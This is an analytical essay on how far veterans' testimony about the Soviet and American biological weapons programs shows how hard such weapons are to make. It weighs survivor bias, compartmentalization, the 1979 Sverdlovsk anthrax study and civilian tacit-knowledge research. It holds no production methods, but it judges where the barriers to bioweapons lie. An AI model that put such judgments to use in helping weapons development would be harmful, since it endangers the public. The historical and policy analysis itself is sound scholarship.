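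"More important" is easier to defend. Milton Leitenberg's lecture slides for the University of Maryland (2013) state that every agent the Soviet Union produced and stockpiled belonged to the program's first generation, which did not use genetic engineering. Smithson thinks some engineered strains also became weapons. Either way, the military institutes had built up most of the arsenal before Biopreparat existed. Many Biopreparat scientists worked on the more ambitious task of improving it, so the difficulties they describe may not reflect how hard it is to make a simpler weapon.

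The military veterans might not say that making biological weapons was easy. Igor Domaradskij, a Biopreparat scientist, claimed that the older program was so unproductive in the late 1960s that commanders considered ending it. But none of those commanders has confirmed this.

The two sides also overlapped. The 15th Directorate funded Biopreparat and supplied most of its staff, according to Smithson. After the 1979 leak, the military moved production from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, the plant Alibek later commanded. Biopreparat witnesses can therefore describe production, but their testimony is weaker on whether finished weapons worked, because the Defense Ministry ran the open-air test site.

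### What military colleagues let slip

Biopreparat staff learned about the military side mostly by talking informally with military scientists, either while working together or, as Zilinskas puts it, "in relaxed situations". He and Leitenberg always asked their interviewees how the Soviet Union planned to use the weapons. None had the clearance to know, so Zilinskas calls their answers "educated conjectures". Many named China as the target, but Leitenberg's slides list the target as an open question.

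Some of this hearsay had passed through several people. Vladimir Pasechnik described a memorandum in which the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov urged the leadership to use new biotechnology for weapons. Pasechnik had never read the memorandum, but friends at the Academy of Sciences had told him what it said.

Senior Soviet officers may not be able to supply the missing testimony. Between 1990 and 1993, John Hines and his colleagues interviewed high-level Soviet military planners and analysts, who talked at length about nuclear weapons. Zilinskas reports that the words "biology" and "biological" do not appear in the resulting two volumes. He thinks secrecy was so tight that few people even on the General Staff knew about the biological weapons program.

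Informal talk is a poor source on difficulty because it conveys results better than effort. A colonel may mention over dinner that a trial went well but not that four others failed, or complain about the failures and leave out the success. Either way, his listener learns little about how many attempts the work needed.

Claims about military hardware can also make the program look more capable than it was. Alibek described plans to put biological weapons on the SS-18, a long-range missile, and Smithson repeats this in her 2025 article. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Leitenberg and Zilinskas concluded that the Soviet Union never completed or tested such a system. Leitenberg adds in his slides that the claim was missing from Alibek's debriefings and that development had stalled. A reader who believed the claim would wrongly think that Soviet engineers had solved this delivery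 problem.

### What each witness could see

Soviet secrecy also limited what Biopreparat's own staff were told. Leitenberg describes three levels of awareness. Outsiders were told that an institute did civilian work, and a second, more secret cover story was that it did defensive research. Only people with an "F clearance" were officially told that the work was for weapons. At Vector, 30 of 4,200 staff had that clearance. Domaradskij scoffed at the idea that the rest were ignorant, saying that only someone with milk still wet on his lips could have failed to understand.

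He may well be right about the purpose, but a scientist who guesses that her work is for a weapon still doesn't know how her colleagues' work is progressing. Scientists had instructions not to discuss their work with neighboring laboratories, and Smithson writes that few ever knew the full scope of the work even in their own institute. *Ужасы нашего городка* (2026), Dossier Center's investigation of Russia's military laboratories, quotes a former employee of a Russian chemical weapons institute who described the same arrangement: "You don't know what the person sitting next to you is working on."

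A bench scientist knew how long it took to get an organism to behave as planned, but might never learn whether anyone could produce it in quantity. A production engineer struggled to scale up an organism that already worked, without knowing how many others the laboratory had abandoned. A manager followed more stages, but largely through reports, and Smithson notes that Soviet workers commonly falsified production records. Each could honestly call the work hard or routine while describing only one stage.

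Some of the work was unknown even to the scientists who benefited from it. The Soviet anti-plague system, a public health network that guarded against dangerous diseases, collected organisms in the field and studied them. Zilinskas found that its institutes passed on results that saved Biopreparat and the military from repeating the studies, although most and perhaps all of their directors knew little about the weapons program as a whole. Because the program was compartmentalized, a Biopreparat scientist who says a project took four years may be leaving out years of work by people he never met, which would make the task sound easier than it was.

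Few people had an overview of the whole program. Smithson says that top staff such as Alibek did, whereas Zilinskas says that even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance for high-level decisions. Both statements can be true if Alibek knew about the technical work but not the war plans. Leitenberg's slides list only four people who "know everything" in 1990, none of them a biologist: Mikhail Gorbachev, the defense minister, the head of the KGB and the party secretary for the defense industry.

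An interviewer can partly overcome this by speaking to people from every stage, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tried to do. But the people who tested weapons for the military and decided whether to accept them are mostly missing.

### How witnesses drop out

The Soviet program began in 1928, and its founder, Yakov Fishman, fell victim to Stalin's purges. Yefim Smirnov, who directed the military work for some thirty years, died in 1989. By 2008, when the oral history began, few people could have remembered working out the basics without experienced colleagues to teach them. The lack of testimony from that early period probably makes starting from nothing look easier than it was.

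Reluctance to talk may have the opposite effect. Alibek writes in *Biohazard* that if he had stayed in Russia, he would be a major general and readers would never have heard his name. People whose careers went well had less reason to leave and talk. If their projects also went well, the interviews overrepresent disappointing projects and make the work look harder than it was.

Russia's ban on disclosure most affects scientists who still live there. Zilinskas found that scientists in other former Soviet republics spoke more freely about their work in the anti-plague system but knew less about weapons. The law therefore silences many of the best-informed witnesses, including those who helped build the stockpile, so success probably looks rarer than it was. Retired generals can publish the official claim that the work was defensive, but that claim is not evidence of how hard the weapons were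 to make.

**Length of service.** Interviews with the people present when a program closes overrepresent slow projects. Suppose an institute starts two projects every year, one that takes a year and one that takes nine. The average project lasts five years, but when the institute closes, nine of its ten current projects are nine-year ones. If the teams are equal in size and each scientist says how long their current project takes, the average answer will be 8.2 years, even though nobody has exaggerated.

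People who failed early and left are also missing. Their absence makes the work look easier, because the remaining witnesses are those who could do it. This effect may be weaker in the Soviet case. Smithson reports that many scientists there objected to the work but felt they could not quit without extreme consequences, so fewer would have left voluntarily than in an ordinary laboratory.

**Discovery of the program.** Large, long-running programs have more chances to produce a defector. The Soviet Union broke the treaty for about 18 years before the outside world had good evidence, and Smithson puts the program's workforce at about 65,000. If it had been that size throughout, it would have accumulated 1.17 million person-years of work. A 50-person program that ran for three years would accumulate 150. If everyone were equally likely to defect in any given year, the Soviet program would produce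 7,800 defectors for every one from the small program. Iraq's program had only about 500 people, but United Nations inspectors uncovered it after Iraq lost a war.

A small state program that succeeded and kept its weapons in storage could therefore remain unknown, which would make success look harder than it is. Unknown terrorist attempts probably have the opposite effect, because most of them are likely failures. A group that kills thousands of people with a disease is likely to attract attention, but one that gives up after a year of spoiled cultures may leave no trace. Police learned how badly Aum Shinrikyo had done with biology largely because the group had attacked people with nerve gas.

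### What survivors can say about a barrier

Survivor bias makes the claim that the work must take many years look stronger than it is, because military veterans are missing from the testimony and slow projects are overrepresented. When a veteran says "it took us five years", that is good evidence that people with the same means can do it in five, but much weaker evidence that nobody with those means could do it in two.

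The other claim is that most people who try will fail. The testimony may make the barrier look too low, because the witnesses come from programs that lasted, and people who gave up early rarely appear. Estimating the failure rate would require knowing how many teams or projects started, including those that produced nothing, and interviews with successful scientists can't establish that.

Veterans' testimony is more useful for learning what went wrong. If a production engineer saw a process fail after it moved to another plant, that failure happened even if other veterans were never interviewed. Who was interviewed matters when someone uses that case to estimate how often such moves fail.

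### The witnesses who would matter most

The most valuable missing witnesses are people from the military institutes at Kirov, Zagorsk and Sverdlovsk who developed an ordinary agent from the laboratory stage into a weapon the army accepted. They could say how long the first weapon took, whether the next one went faster, and how many the army rejected. Their answers would help distinguish the difficulty of making any biological weapon from that of Biopreparat's more advanced projects.

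Leitenberg's slides for the University of Maryland mention a much smaller group, ten to twelve identified individuals who went to Iran after the Soviet collapse. About half went on short-term contracts, and none came from the four main Biopreparat institutes. If any did weapons-related work in Iran, their experience would be a rare test of whether specialists can still do the work away from the team that trained them.

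Technicians also deserve more attention than they usually get. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* notes that scientists with doctorates were a minority and technicians acquired sensitive knowledge of their own. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's oral history did include technicians.

New publications in 2025 and 2026 have done little to fill these gaps. Smithson says she has interviewed over a hundred Soviet weapons scientists, many more than the dozen or so whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas reached. The Soviet interviews and site visits for which she gives dates took place between about 1998 and 2004. Her article does not tabulate how long tasks took or how often they failed, so her larger sample doesn't yet help much in judging difficulty. The opening chapters of Annie Jacobsen's 2026 book again rely on Biopreparat scientists.

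Dossier Center comes closer to the people who haven't testified. It obtained hundreds of documents, some from today's closed military institutes, and it quotes an unnamed Russian scientist familiar with the program. He says that a small group can do "this kind of work" without a large organization. But he was explaining why such research is hard to tell apart from ordinary biology, and he doesn't claim to have turned an agent into a weapon. Neither the documents nor his remarks show how long the Soviet military took to develop its weapons.

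Archives have helped more with the early years. Anthony Rimmington, in *Stalin's Secret Weapon* (2018), concluded that the Stalin-era program was far more extensive than historians had thought. Better records of the later work may also survive. According to Leitenberg's slides, KGB departments in each institute kept its documents, and Alibek told PBS that Russia had stored all the production documentation. A list of projects with their start and end dates and outcomes would let historians count the quick successes and early failures that are now missing, without needing the recipes.

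## How much of the testimony do documents and other evidence confirm?

*The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, draws on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, papers from the Communist Party's Central Committee, and declassified American and British files. The Central Committee papers can show when officials made a decision, but those officials had little reason to record why a culture died. The American and British files mostly record what outsiders suspected. Leitenberg and Zilinskas therefore had to ask people who had worked in the laboratories what happened there.

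Official records would provide more evidence if governments released them, but Russia keeps its archives closed and Western governments have declassified little from after 1990. Pasechnik and Alibek were talking to debriefers in those years, so the most useful Western files are probably still unreleased. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the two historians as saying that the CIA and perhaps other agencies hold an unknown number of reports that the historians have not seen.

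The open files are less independent of the testimony than a reader might expect. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified papers on the Sverdlovsk anthrax deaths, note that the CIA's sources were mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. If an intelligence file agrees with a defector, a historian has to find out whether the defector was its source before treating it as independent confirmation.

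In *Mysteries of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), the historian Alex Wellerstein draws on his notes from a talk Leitenberg gave in Washington about the book. When asked about Alibek, Leitenberg said, more or less, that "some of Alibek is right, some is not". Wellerstein adds that historians of Soviet weapons rely on intelligence reports, interviews with people who may not want to tell the truth, and the occasional smuggled document that may be false. He finds American weapons history much more straightforward.

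### What reviewers and later historians made of the 2012 history

According to Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, Leitenberg and Zilinskas described the existing picture of the program as incomplete and pieced together from a few, often flawed, primary sources. Seth Carus (2014), in a review that shares the book's title, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, called their book the most detailed single account yet written, but neither comprehensive nor definitive. He noted that most of the interviewees from the program were bench scientists and their managers. The book has nothing on the laboratories that served the intelligence services, and for some projects the historians found only code names.

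Carus thought one of the biggest gaps in the book was in its coverage of the weapons. The historians could describe only two, a small bomb and an aircraft sprayer, and he found it hard to believe that so large a program had produced so little. He blamed the book's omissions mostly on the secrecy that Russia still imposes. That secrecy may explain why the list is so short, although people who think biological weapons are hard to make can cite the list as evidence of failure.

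Even the origin of the small bomb is somewhat uncertain. The historians concluded that Soviet engineers had copied a declassified American design, but the Federation of American Scientists and Wellerstein name different American models as the original, so at least one of them has misidentified it. The copying claim may still be right, since it comes from comparing two designs rather than from anyone's memory.

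Carus still thought the work was hard despite the gaps. He wrote that turning living organisms into weapons of mass death is in many ways a greater scientific challenge than building a nuclear weapon, because microbes can gain or lose traits without warning. This is a specialist's judgment based on the same interviews, and it adds no new observations. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review for the US Air Force's Air University, Justin Theriot claimed that most of the book deals with the defensive side of the program because secrecy still hides the offensive side. His claim is hard to reconcile with Carus's description, which includes detailed accounts of the main weapons institutes and of open-air testing.

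Anthony Rimmington has since added sources that the 2012 history lacked. His book on the Stalin years uses declassified reports from Britain's Secret Intelligence Service. *The Soviet Union's Invisible Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Rimmington 2021) covers Biopreparat and draws partly on interviews with British bioscience companies that had dealt with it. Company staff had no weapons career to defend or regret, but they met Biopreparat as a civilian business, so they can say more about its equipment and competence than about its secret work.

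Several British intelligence reports from 1924 and 1925, now in the National Archives at Kew, describe Soviet "bacteriological bombs", but these documents are themselves a form of testimony. The claim must have come from an agent or informant, and historians know little about who that was or what he had seen. Rimmington attributes two arrests to the exposure of a British spy ring in Leningrad, but he also cites an account that links the arrests of Soviet microbiologists to a German network. Leitenberg and Zilinskas date the program's start to 1928. If the earlier reports were accurate, Soviet scientists had been learning for at least four years longer than the standard history allows, which matters for judging how difficult the weapons were to make.

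### Sverdlovsk

The anthrax outbreak of April and May 1979 is the best available test of testimony about the Soviet program, because people gave incompatible accounts of it for more than a decade before anyone could check them at the site.

The first accounts of the Sverdlovsk outbreak came from émigrés. In October 1979, a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt reported that a germ accident had killed thousands. That same month, the CIA received another émigré's story, which described 40 to 60 deaths in May. Early in 1980, the newspaper reported an explosion at a secret military installation near Sverdlovsk and put the dead at about a thousand.

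Soviet officials replied that people had eaten tainted meat. American intelligence analysts never believed this, but some Western scientists took it seriously. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, and he was not persuaded. The sources were second-hand, and an American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time said he had noticed nothing unusual. Meselson also helped discredit an American accusation that Soviet allies had used a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia.

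In 1988 two Soviet physicians who had gone to Sverdlovsk to deal with the outbreak presented their data in the United States. They listed 64 deaths among 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Meselson called the explanation that contaminated meat was the cause "completely plausible", though he wanted a proper investigation, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it.

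The official story weakened after 1990, when Russian newspapers interviewed local doctors who doubted it. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted President Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, as saying that the KGB had admitted a military cause. His account was secondhand, and the chairman of his disarmament committee then expressed doubt.

Meselson led a team to the city in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, learned from local medical officials that the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records. They had to reconstruct the outbreak from what was left:

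- a list of 68 people who had died, which the government had drawn up to compensate their families
- 66 grave markers in the part of a cemetery set aside for anthrax victims
- pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies
- hospital lists and the full case histories of five survivors
- interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, and with nine survivors or their relatives.

The sociologist Jeanne Guillemin directed the interviews about where each person had worked and been before falling ill. The team then mapped 66 patients at their probable daytime locations. Sixty were in a narrow strip about four kilometers long, which ran from the military microbiology facility, Compound 19, to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometers away.

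Nine patients neither lived nor regularly worked in the affected part of the city, and these apparent exceptions were the most useful cases. Five of them had attended military reserve classes inside the strip, at an army base next to Compound 19. Their families said the classes began on Monday 2 April, and one family's diary confirmed this. The local airport's weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day. In the rest of April, fewer than 2% of the airport's reports recorded wind from that direction. The earliest illness the team could date began on 4 April.

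The anthrax victims were in a straight line downwind of a laboratory, which tainted meat would not explain. The pathologists who did the autopsies had also published evidence that the victims inhaled the bacteria. In The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab*, Meselson called the result "definitive proof". His conclusion is more credible because it contradicted his own earlier position. He had defended the meat story before the Senate five years earlier.

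Interviews were essential to the study, but the team used them differently from the interviews with weapons scientists. They asked a widow where her husband had worked rather than why he had died. Witnesses were likely to know the answers to such simple questions, and no family could have arranged for its answer to match the other families' answers or the wind direction.

The map made it possible to check the earlier accounts. The émigrés who blamed the military site were right about the source, but the newspaper's death tolls were more than ten times too high. The Soviet physicians were nearly right about the dates and the number of deaths, which they put at 64, but wrong about how the victims had caught the disease. Anyone who judged the two accounts by their death tolls would have believed the physicians. Accurate details are therefore weak evidence that a speaker is right about the cause,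 especially when the speaker's government has approved the explanation.

American analysts were right about the main point but made other mistakes. They thought later victims must have eaten meat from infected cattle, because deaths continued for weeks after any plausible accident. Meselson and colleagues showed that a single day's exposure could account for the late cases. A CIA memorandum from about 1980 also cited as evidence the Soviets' almost exclusive use of military forces to deal with the outbreak, but the investigators found that military personnel had played little or no part in the public health measures.

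The compensation list also contradicts a Russian general's denial. In 1998 Lieutenant General Valentin Yevstigneyev, a senior defense ministry official, told an interviewer that nobody on the base had fallen ill, but the list includes five people who lived in Compound 19. Yevstigneyev had not been there in 1979, so he was repeating what he had heard, read or been told to say.

The study did not establish what the military had been doing in the compound or what caused the release. People from the Soviet program later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter. The map is consistent with that account, but also with other accidents. The study also left the amount released uncertain. Its low and high estimates differed by a factor of about 150, and even the high one was far below what American analysts believed. William Patrick recalled that he and other experts "hooted" when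 Meselson presented it. A release as small as the study estimated could have come from defensive research, whereas Alibek said the compound produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

The evidence from Sverdlovsk confirms testimony that the site existed, that it handled anthrax and that the government lied about the deaths. It reveals little about how long the work had taken or how many attempts had failed, and whether the site had a working weapon is a separate question.

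### "Two decades" against the calendar

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley paraphrases veterans of the American program as describing "two decades" of learning, but she doesn't name them or say which years they meant. The American program left better records than the Soviet one, so its dates provide a partial check on this claim.

The historian William Vogel (2021), in *The Mighty Microbe Can Go to War*, traces the program to the autumn of 1941, when scientists from the National Academy of Sciences began secretly studying with the military whether germs could be practical weapons. In December 1942 they brought in Ira Baldwin, a soil bacteriologist who helped organize the research. Two decades after these dates would be 1961 or 1962.

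By then the Army had been manufacturing biological agents for years. Its own history, *U.S. Army Activity in the U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, which it gave to the Senate in 1977, dates production at the Pine Bluff factory from 1954 to 1967. Production therefore began about 13 years after the program did, and roughly seven years before the veterans would have felt they knew enough. The later history gives a third date, describing the program as only just reaching fruition when Nixon ended it in 1969.

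These dates conflict only if they are meant to mark the same achievement. A factory can produce an agent before the scientists who developed it can predict how it will behave outdoors, and an army can want better weapons long after its scientists are satisfied. The dates differ mainly because they reflect different standards for knowing enough. "Two decades" may accurately report when Fort Detrick's scientists became confident, but quoting it as the time the United States needed to begin making biological agents for weapons overstates that time by about half.

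The 13 years are also an imperfect measure of difficulty because they include the end of one war and all of another, and budgets and priorities changed during that time. Starting production also does not prove that the product was an effective weapon. A better check would compare the veterans' accounts with the dates when the Army accepted each weapon and with reports of the earlier trials. If those records show that scientists were still getting surprising results in the late 1950s, they would support the longer figure.

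One part of the veterans' story needs correcting. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley says the American program started with no earlier weapons expertise. But William Vogel writes that Britain and Canada had been running biological warfare programs since the late 1930s and began to share information with the Americans. The Americans still had to learn most of the work themselves, but because they had some help, their two decades are not an exact measure of how long the work takes without it.

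### When the documents are wrong

Soviet records may be no more reliable than Soviet witnesses. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's interviewees are right about faked results, and Amy Smithson is right about falsified production records, a historian who gets into a Russian archive may read that a team met its target in three years when it never did. Such records would make the work look easier than it was.

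The evidence that Soviet institutes falsified reports is itself testimony. No open archive lets historians compare a faked report with what happened, and former staff have some reason to blame their colleagues. The claim is still plausible, because managers throughout the Soviet economy had the same incentive to report that they had met the plan. Historians could test it with letters between institutes. If one institute reported success with a strain, and the institute that received the strain complained that it did not perform as described, the complaint would be good evidence because the second institute's staff had no interest in covering up the first institute's failure.

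Even counts of employees are hard to interpret, because they cover different groups. A figure of 30,000 scientists is attributed to Alibek, while Theriot, summarizing the 2012 history, gives 65,000. Rimmington uses "more than 30,000" for all of Biopreparat's personnel at its height, including technicians, guards and cooks as well as scientists. Theriot's 65,000 covers scientists, engineers and support staff across the whole program, including the military institutes and other ministries.

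It is also unclear whether 65,000 people worked in the program at once. Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Book Review* (2019) says that the program employed more than 65,000 people from 1928 to 1992, which could mean everyone who ever worked there. If so, and if the average person stayed for 16 of those 64 years (a number invented for illustration), the average workforce would have been about 16,000. The program seems to have needed much less labor on this reading than if all 65,000 worked there at once. Neither total shows how many people it takes to make a weapon, because the program had dozens of projects and many employees who never worked on one.

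Even accurate documents can mislead by understating how difficult the work was. In *Restricted science*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye (2014) compared a published scientific paper with what the researchers said in interviews. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics laboratory, announced a bacterial cell that ran on a laboratory-made genome. Its paper said in two sentences that the team had met problems at one stage and overcome them. In interviews, the team said that this stage had routinely failed for two years and that the scientist responsible had asked to move to another project.

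The comparison shows why interviews can be better evidence of difficulty than publications, even when nobody has falsified anything. Journal papers focus on results, so authors leave out most of what went wrong. Fye interviewed these scientists about three years after the paper appeared, so the two years they reported is more dependable than a duration someone recalls after four decades.

### Civilian laboratories

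Research on civilian biology provides the best check that does not rely on weapons veterans, because the scientists involved can speak freely and have no past secret work to explain. In *The Need for Greater Multidisciplinary, Sociotechnical Analysis*, written for the CIA's journal, Kathleen Vogel summarizes her study of a New York virus laboratory. Its staff could buy most of what they needed. The obstacle was one preparation that came out properly only if the person making it could tell by sight and feel when it was ready. Others who tried to repeat the experiment failed, even with free access to the materials and written procedures. Vogel says that even specialists in the same virus have found the skill hard to acquire.

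The most telling case is still the visitor from Belgium. On the podcast, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said he trained for about a year, but she and Fye wrote in their 2014 article, citing Vogel's book, that he spent six years in the New York laboratory and still could not repeat his work at home. Both accounts can be true if he learned the step in the first year and stayed on for other work. His failure in Belgium would then be more striking, because he had years of practice, and it would suggest that something about the place mattered as well as his skill.

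This evidence is independent of the veterans but not of Vogel, one of the two researchers who interviewed them for the oral history. She studied the virus laboratory with the same interest in tacit knowledge. A researcher who expected equipment and money to matter most might have spent more time with groups that repeated the experiment easily, if there were any. Vogel does not report in her summary how many groups tried to repeat it or how many succeeded.

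Numbers from the Venter Institute help a little. Two researchers there worked side by side with the same reagents, and one tried to copy exactly what the other, an expert, did. The expert got 2,000 successful results and her colleague got 20. This comes close to measuring tacit skill directly, because they could count their results that day instead of relying on memory. The hundredfold gap could be a serious barrier for some tasks, but only a minor inconvenience where one success is enough.

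Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Fye also mention that the drug company Amgen could not reproduce 89% of the findings in 53 major cancer papers. This supports the veterans' testimony less than the virus case does, because some of those findings may have been false, and even skilled scientists cannot reproduce a false result. In the virus case, the New York laboratory could repeat its own work, so the result was real and the failures elsewhere need another explanation.

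### Which claims have outside support

Most of the claims that outsiders have confirmed are about things that leave physical traces, such as a factory or a pattern of deaths. An American team visited the Stepnogorsk plant in 1995 and confirmed that it existed, as Alibek had said. The argument about difficulty depends on claims about how long projects took and why, and these have been tested much less. If a witness is right about a factory, that is some reason to trust his honesty, but it doesn't show that he remembers correctly how long a project took or understood why it was slow.

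| Claim | Kind | Witness | First-hand? | How checked | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk | Event | Émigrés, 1979–80 | Apparently not | Map, wind records and autopsies, by Meselson and colleagues | Confirmed, but the newspaper's death tolls were far too high |
| Tainted meat caused the deaths | Cause | Soviet physicians, 1988 | Partly; they went to the city during the outbreak | The same study | Refuted |
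| Nobody on the Sverdlovsk base fell ill | Event | General Yevstigneyev, 1998 | No | Government compensation list | Refuted; five of the dead lived there |
| A missing filter caused the leak | Cause | People from the Soviet program | Unclear | No independent evidence | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| The Soviet Union had a large anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk | Scale | Alibek | Yes; he ran it | American visit in 1995 | Confirmed |
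| The Soviet Union could put biological weapons on the SS-18 missile | Capability | Alibek | Unclear | Other sources, by Leitenberg and Zilinskas | Rejected |
| American scientists needed two decades to know enough | Duration | American veterans | Yes | Start of the program and of factory production | Compatible with the dates, but not the time to first production |
| The American program started from scratch | Background | Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, from her interviews | No | William Vogel's archival history | Overstated; Britain and Canada shared information |
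| Vector's staff trained for five years | Duration | Soviet veterans | Probably | No open records | Unchecked |
| Soviet scientists faked results | Practice | Soviet veterans | Partly | No open records; Smithson makes a similar claim about production | Plausible, unconfirmed |
| Written procedures were not enough to repeat the work | Cause | Soviet and American veterans | Yes | Civilian laboratories | Supported as a mechanism; size of the effect in weapons work unknown |

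## Did the programs struggle because the task was hard or because they were badly run?

Suppose the veterans are right that their projects were slow, that many failed, and that written procedures did not spare the next team the same trouble. This may be because biological weapons are hard for anyone to make, or because the people in charge ran the programs so badly that their staff would have struggled with a much easier job.

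A scientist who spent his career in one institute can't tell whether its work struggled because the task was hard or because the institute was badly run. Suppose a batch fails in a year when supplies arrive late, the laboratory next door isn't allowed to share what it knows, and the director wants a result before a party congress. The scientist has never tried the same work in a well-supplied laboratory whose neighbors could share what they knew, so he doesn't know whether the batch would have failed there too. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that several possible causes occur together and nobody can separate their effects.

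Politics caused some of the Soviet program's delays, and those delays are not evidence that biological weapons are hard to make. Smithson writes that Stalin's purges killed many of the early military researchers. Trofim Lysenko, an agricultural scientist who rejected genetics and allied himself with the secret police, then crippled Soviet biology for decades, including inside the weapons program.

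The 2016 roundtable by Eden and colleagues on Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book contains the fullest argument about which explanation fits. The book's critics in the roundtable mostly agreed with her. Jacques Hymans raised the most objections, but he also called a lone terrorist making such weapons in his basement "a complete Hollywood fantasy". His objections are more credible because he was not trying to defend the opposite view.

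### What would have counted as success?

Hymans wanted a milestone for biological weapons like the one nuclear scholars use, the date of a country's first test explosion. He argued that without one, nobody can tell how far the barriers would stop someone from getting any biological weapon at all. If he is also right that weapons for mass killing are easier to make than battlefield weapons, some of the delay that veterans describe is the time between having a weapon that could kill many people and having one that generals would accept.

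Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines a weapon by whether it causes mass casualties on delivery, which answers part of this because a weapon can meet that standard without satisfying an army. But when she explains why the Sverdlovsk leak did not involve a weapon, she adds that an agent must also be "tested for dissemination and behavior analysis". A test shows the makers whether a weapon works and may lead them to improve it, but an untested weapon can work too. Her testing requirement therefore brings back some of the army's demand for reliability, which her definition seemed to leave out.

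She adds that the Soviets did not finish the production process for the Sverdlovsk anthrax until the early 1980s, at Stepnogorsk. So they had not met their own standard by 1979, but an unfinished product can still kill on a large scale.

Her definition also affects which cases count as evidence. Philip Egert suggested adding the Rajneeshees, a religious group in Oregon whose members spread salmonella in 1984. She had left them out because their attack was crude and meant only to contaminate a local area. That fits her definition, but it means that a group can deliberately make people ill without counting as evidence against the barriers.

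In a second answer to Hymans, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley said that nearly everything in a weapons program also has a lawful use, so deciding when a state has acquired the capability "will always be a guessing game". The same uncertainty applies to deciding whether a state has failed.

### Was the Soviet program a fair test?

Alexander Montgomery objected that a program can be too badly run to show what is scientifically possible. After reading about the Soviet program's many problems, he wondered "how it ever produced anything useful at all". He concluded that its failure to make weapons from genetically engineered microbes is a poor test of whether it can be done.

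Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program this dysfunctional would fail 98% of the time at a very hard task and 90% of the time at a moderately hard one. Failure is then only about 1.1 times as likely if the task is very hard, so it is almost no evidence about difficulty. Success would be much stronger evidence, because it is five times as likely at the moderately hard task (10%) as at the very hard one (2%).

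Montgomery made his point only about engineered microbes, but the reasoning also applies to the rest of the program. The Soviets made weapons from ordinary disease agents despite the problems that veterans describe. That counts against the idea that the work is nearly impossible, although a huge workforce may have made up for some of the bad management.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the causes can't be separated, because conditions inside and outside a program interact, and their combined effect is larger than the sum of their separate effects. In an invented example, a hard task involves 40 problems and an easy one involves 4, and a well-run team solves a problem in one month while a badly run team takes three. Bad management would then add 8 months to the easy task and 80 months to the hard one.

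| | Easy task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|
| Well-run team | 4 months | 40 months |
| Badly run team | 12 months | 120 months |

The badly run team with the hard task takes 116 months longer than the well-run team with the easy one. Bad management adds 8 months if the task is easy, but 80 if it is hard. A historian could therefore blame management for 7% of the delay if he considers management first, or 69% if he considers the difficulty of the task first. There is no single correct way to divide the delay between the two causes in this case, because bad management adds more time when there is more to learn.

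This makes her theory more realistic but harder to test. By Egert's count, it has three internal and five external factors. Even if each factor could only be good or bad, there would be 256 possible combinations, and her book covers five programs. Montgomery had hoped for a table comparing the programs factor by factor, though she thought it might oversimplify the interactions. Such a table would also have shown how few of the combinations anyone has observed.

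Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's better reply to the charge that the programs were merely badly run is that some bad management is unavoidable. The treaty bans these weapons, so any future state program would have to hide, and she argues that secrecy slows learning. Her argument applies to isolated laboratories and staff who can't consult outsiders, but not to purges or Lysenko's influence, which a future government could avoid. A veteran's account of delays is therefore more useful for predicting another program's progress if he can say whether secrecy or an avoidable problem caused them.

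### The American and Soviet results compared

The two superpowers attempted much the same task under different management. Kavita Berger writes in her review for the Arms Control Association that American scientists could talk to colleagues in other military laboratories, universities and companies, while most Soviet scientists could not. But the Americans often lacked what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls a "heterogeneous engineer", someone who keeps political leaders informed and maintains the support a long project needs, as General Leslie Groves did for the atomic bomb. Without such a person, she says, the American biological program had too little money and support, and its projects stopped and started. Berger reports that Soviet facilities did have people in this role.

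Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asks why Soviet achievements were only similar to American ones by the 1960s, despite a 20-year head start. The usual starting dates, 1928 and 1941, make the head start 13 years. It would be 15 if actual American offensive work started in the autumn of 1943, the date Nolan (2015) quotes from her book in *Exploiting the Challenges to Bioweapons Development*. Either way, the Soviets took longer to get to roughly the same point. Microbes are equally hard to work with in both countries, so the difference must come from the conditions, such as the purges or the help the Americans got from Britain and Canada. This supports her claim that conditions matter, but it can't show how long the work takes in good conditions, because neither program had them.

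Both programs disappointed their armed forces, which is somewhat better evidence that the task was hard. The American program did so even though it had the open discussion that the Soviet one lacked. But each program had its own serious flaw, so they could have disappointed for different reasons. Egert adds that the American program may never have fitted the country's military doctrine. If the armed forces weren't sure what they wanted the weapons for, even good ones might not have satisfied them.

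Changes within the Soviet program provide a closer comparison. According to Nolan, the authorities sometimes eased the restrictions on communication when they wanted a breakthrough or more production, and measurable success rates improved only then. The science was presumably about as hard after the rules changed as before, so this is good evidence that secrecy had caused some of the failures. It doesn't show how many, because officials made these exceptions for projects they cared about, which probably also got more money and better staff.

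Hymans asked how the Soviet program had accomplished anything if, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had described, it was organized in the opposite way from what science needs. He suggested instead that its size and fragmentation may have helped, because scientists in a sprawling system could avoid some of Moscow's interference, while those in Iraq's small program could not escape Saddam Hussein's.

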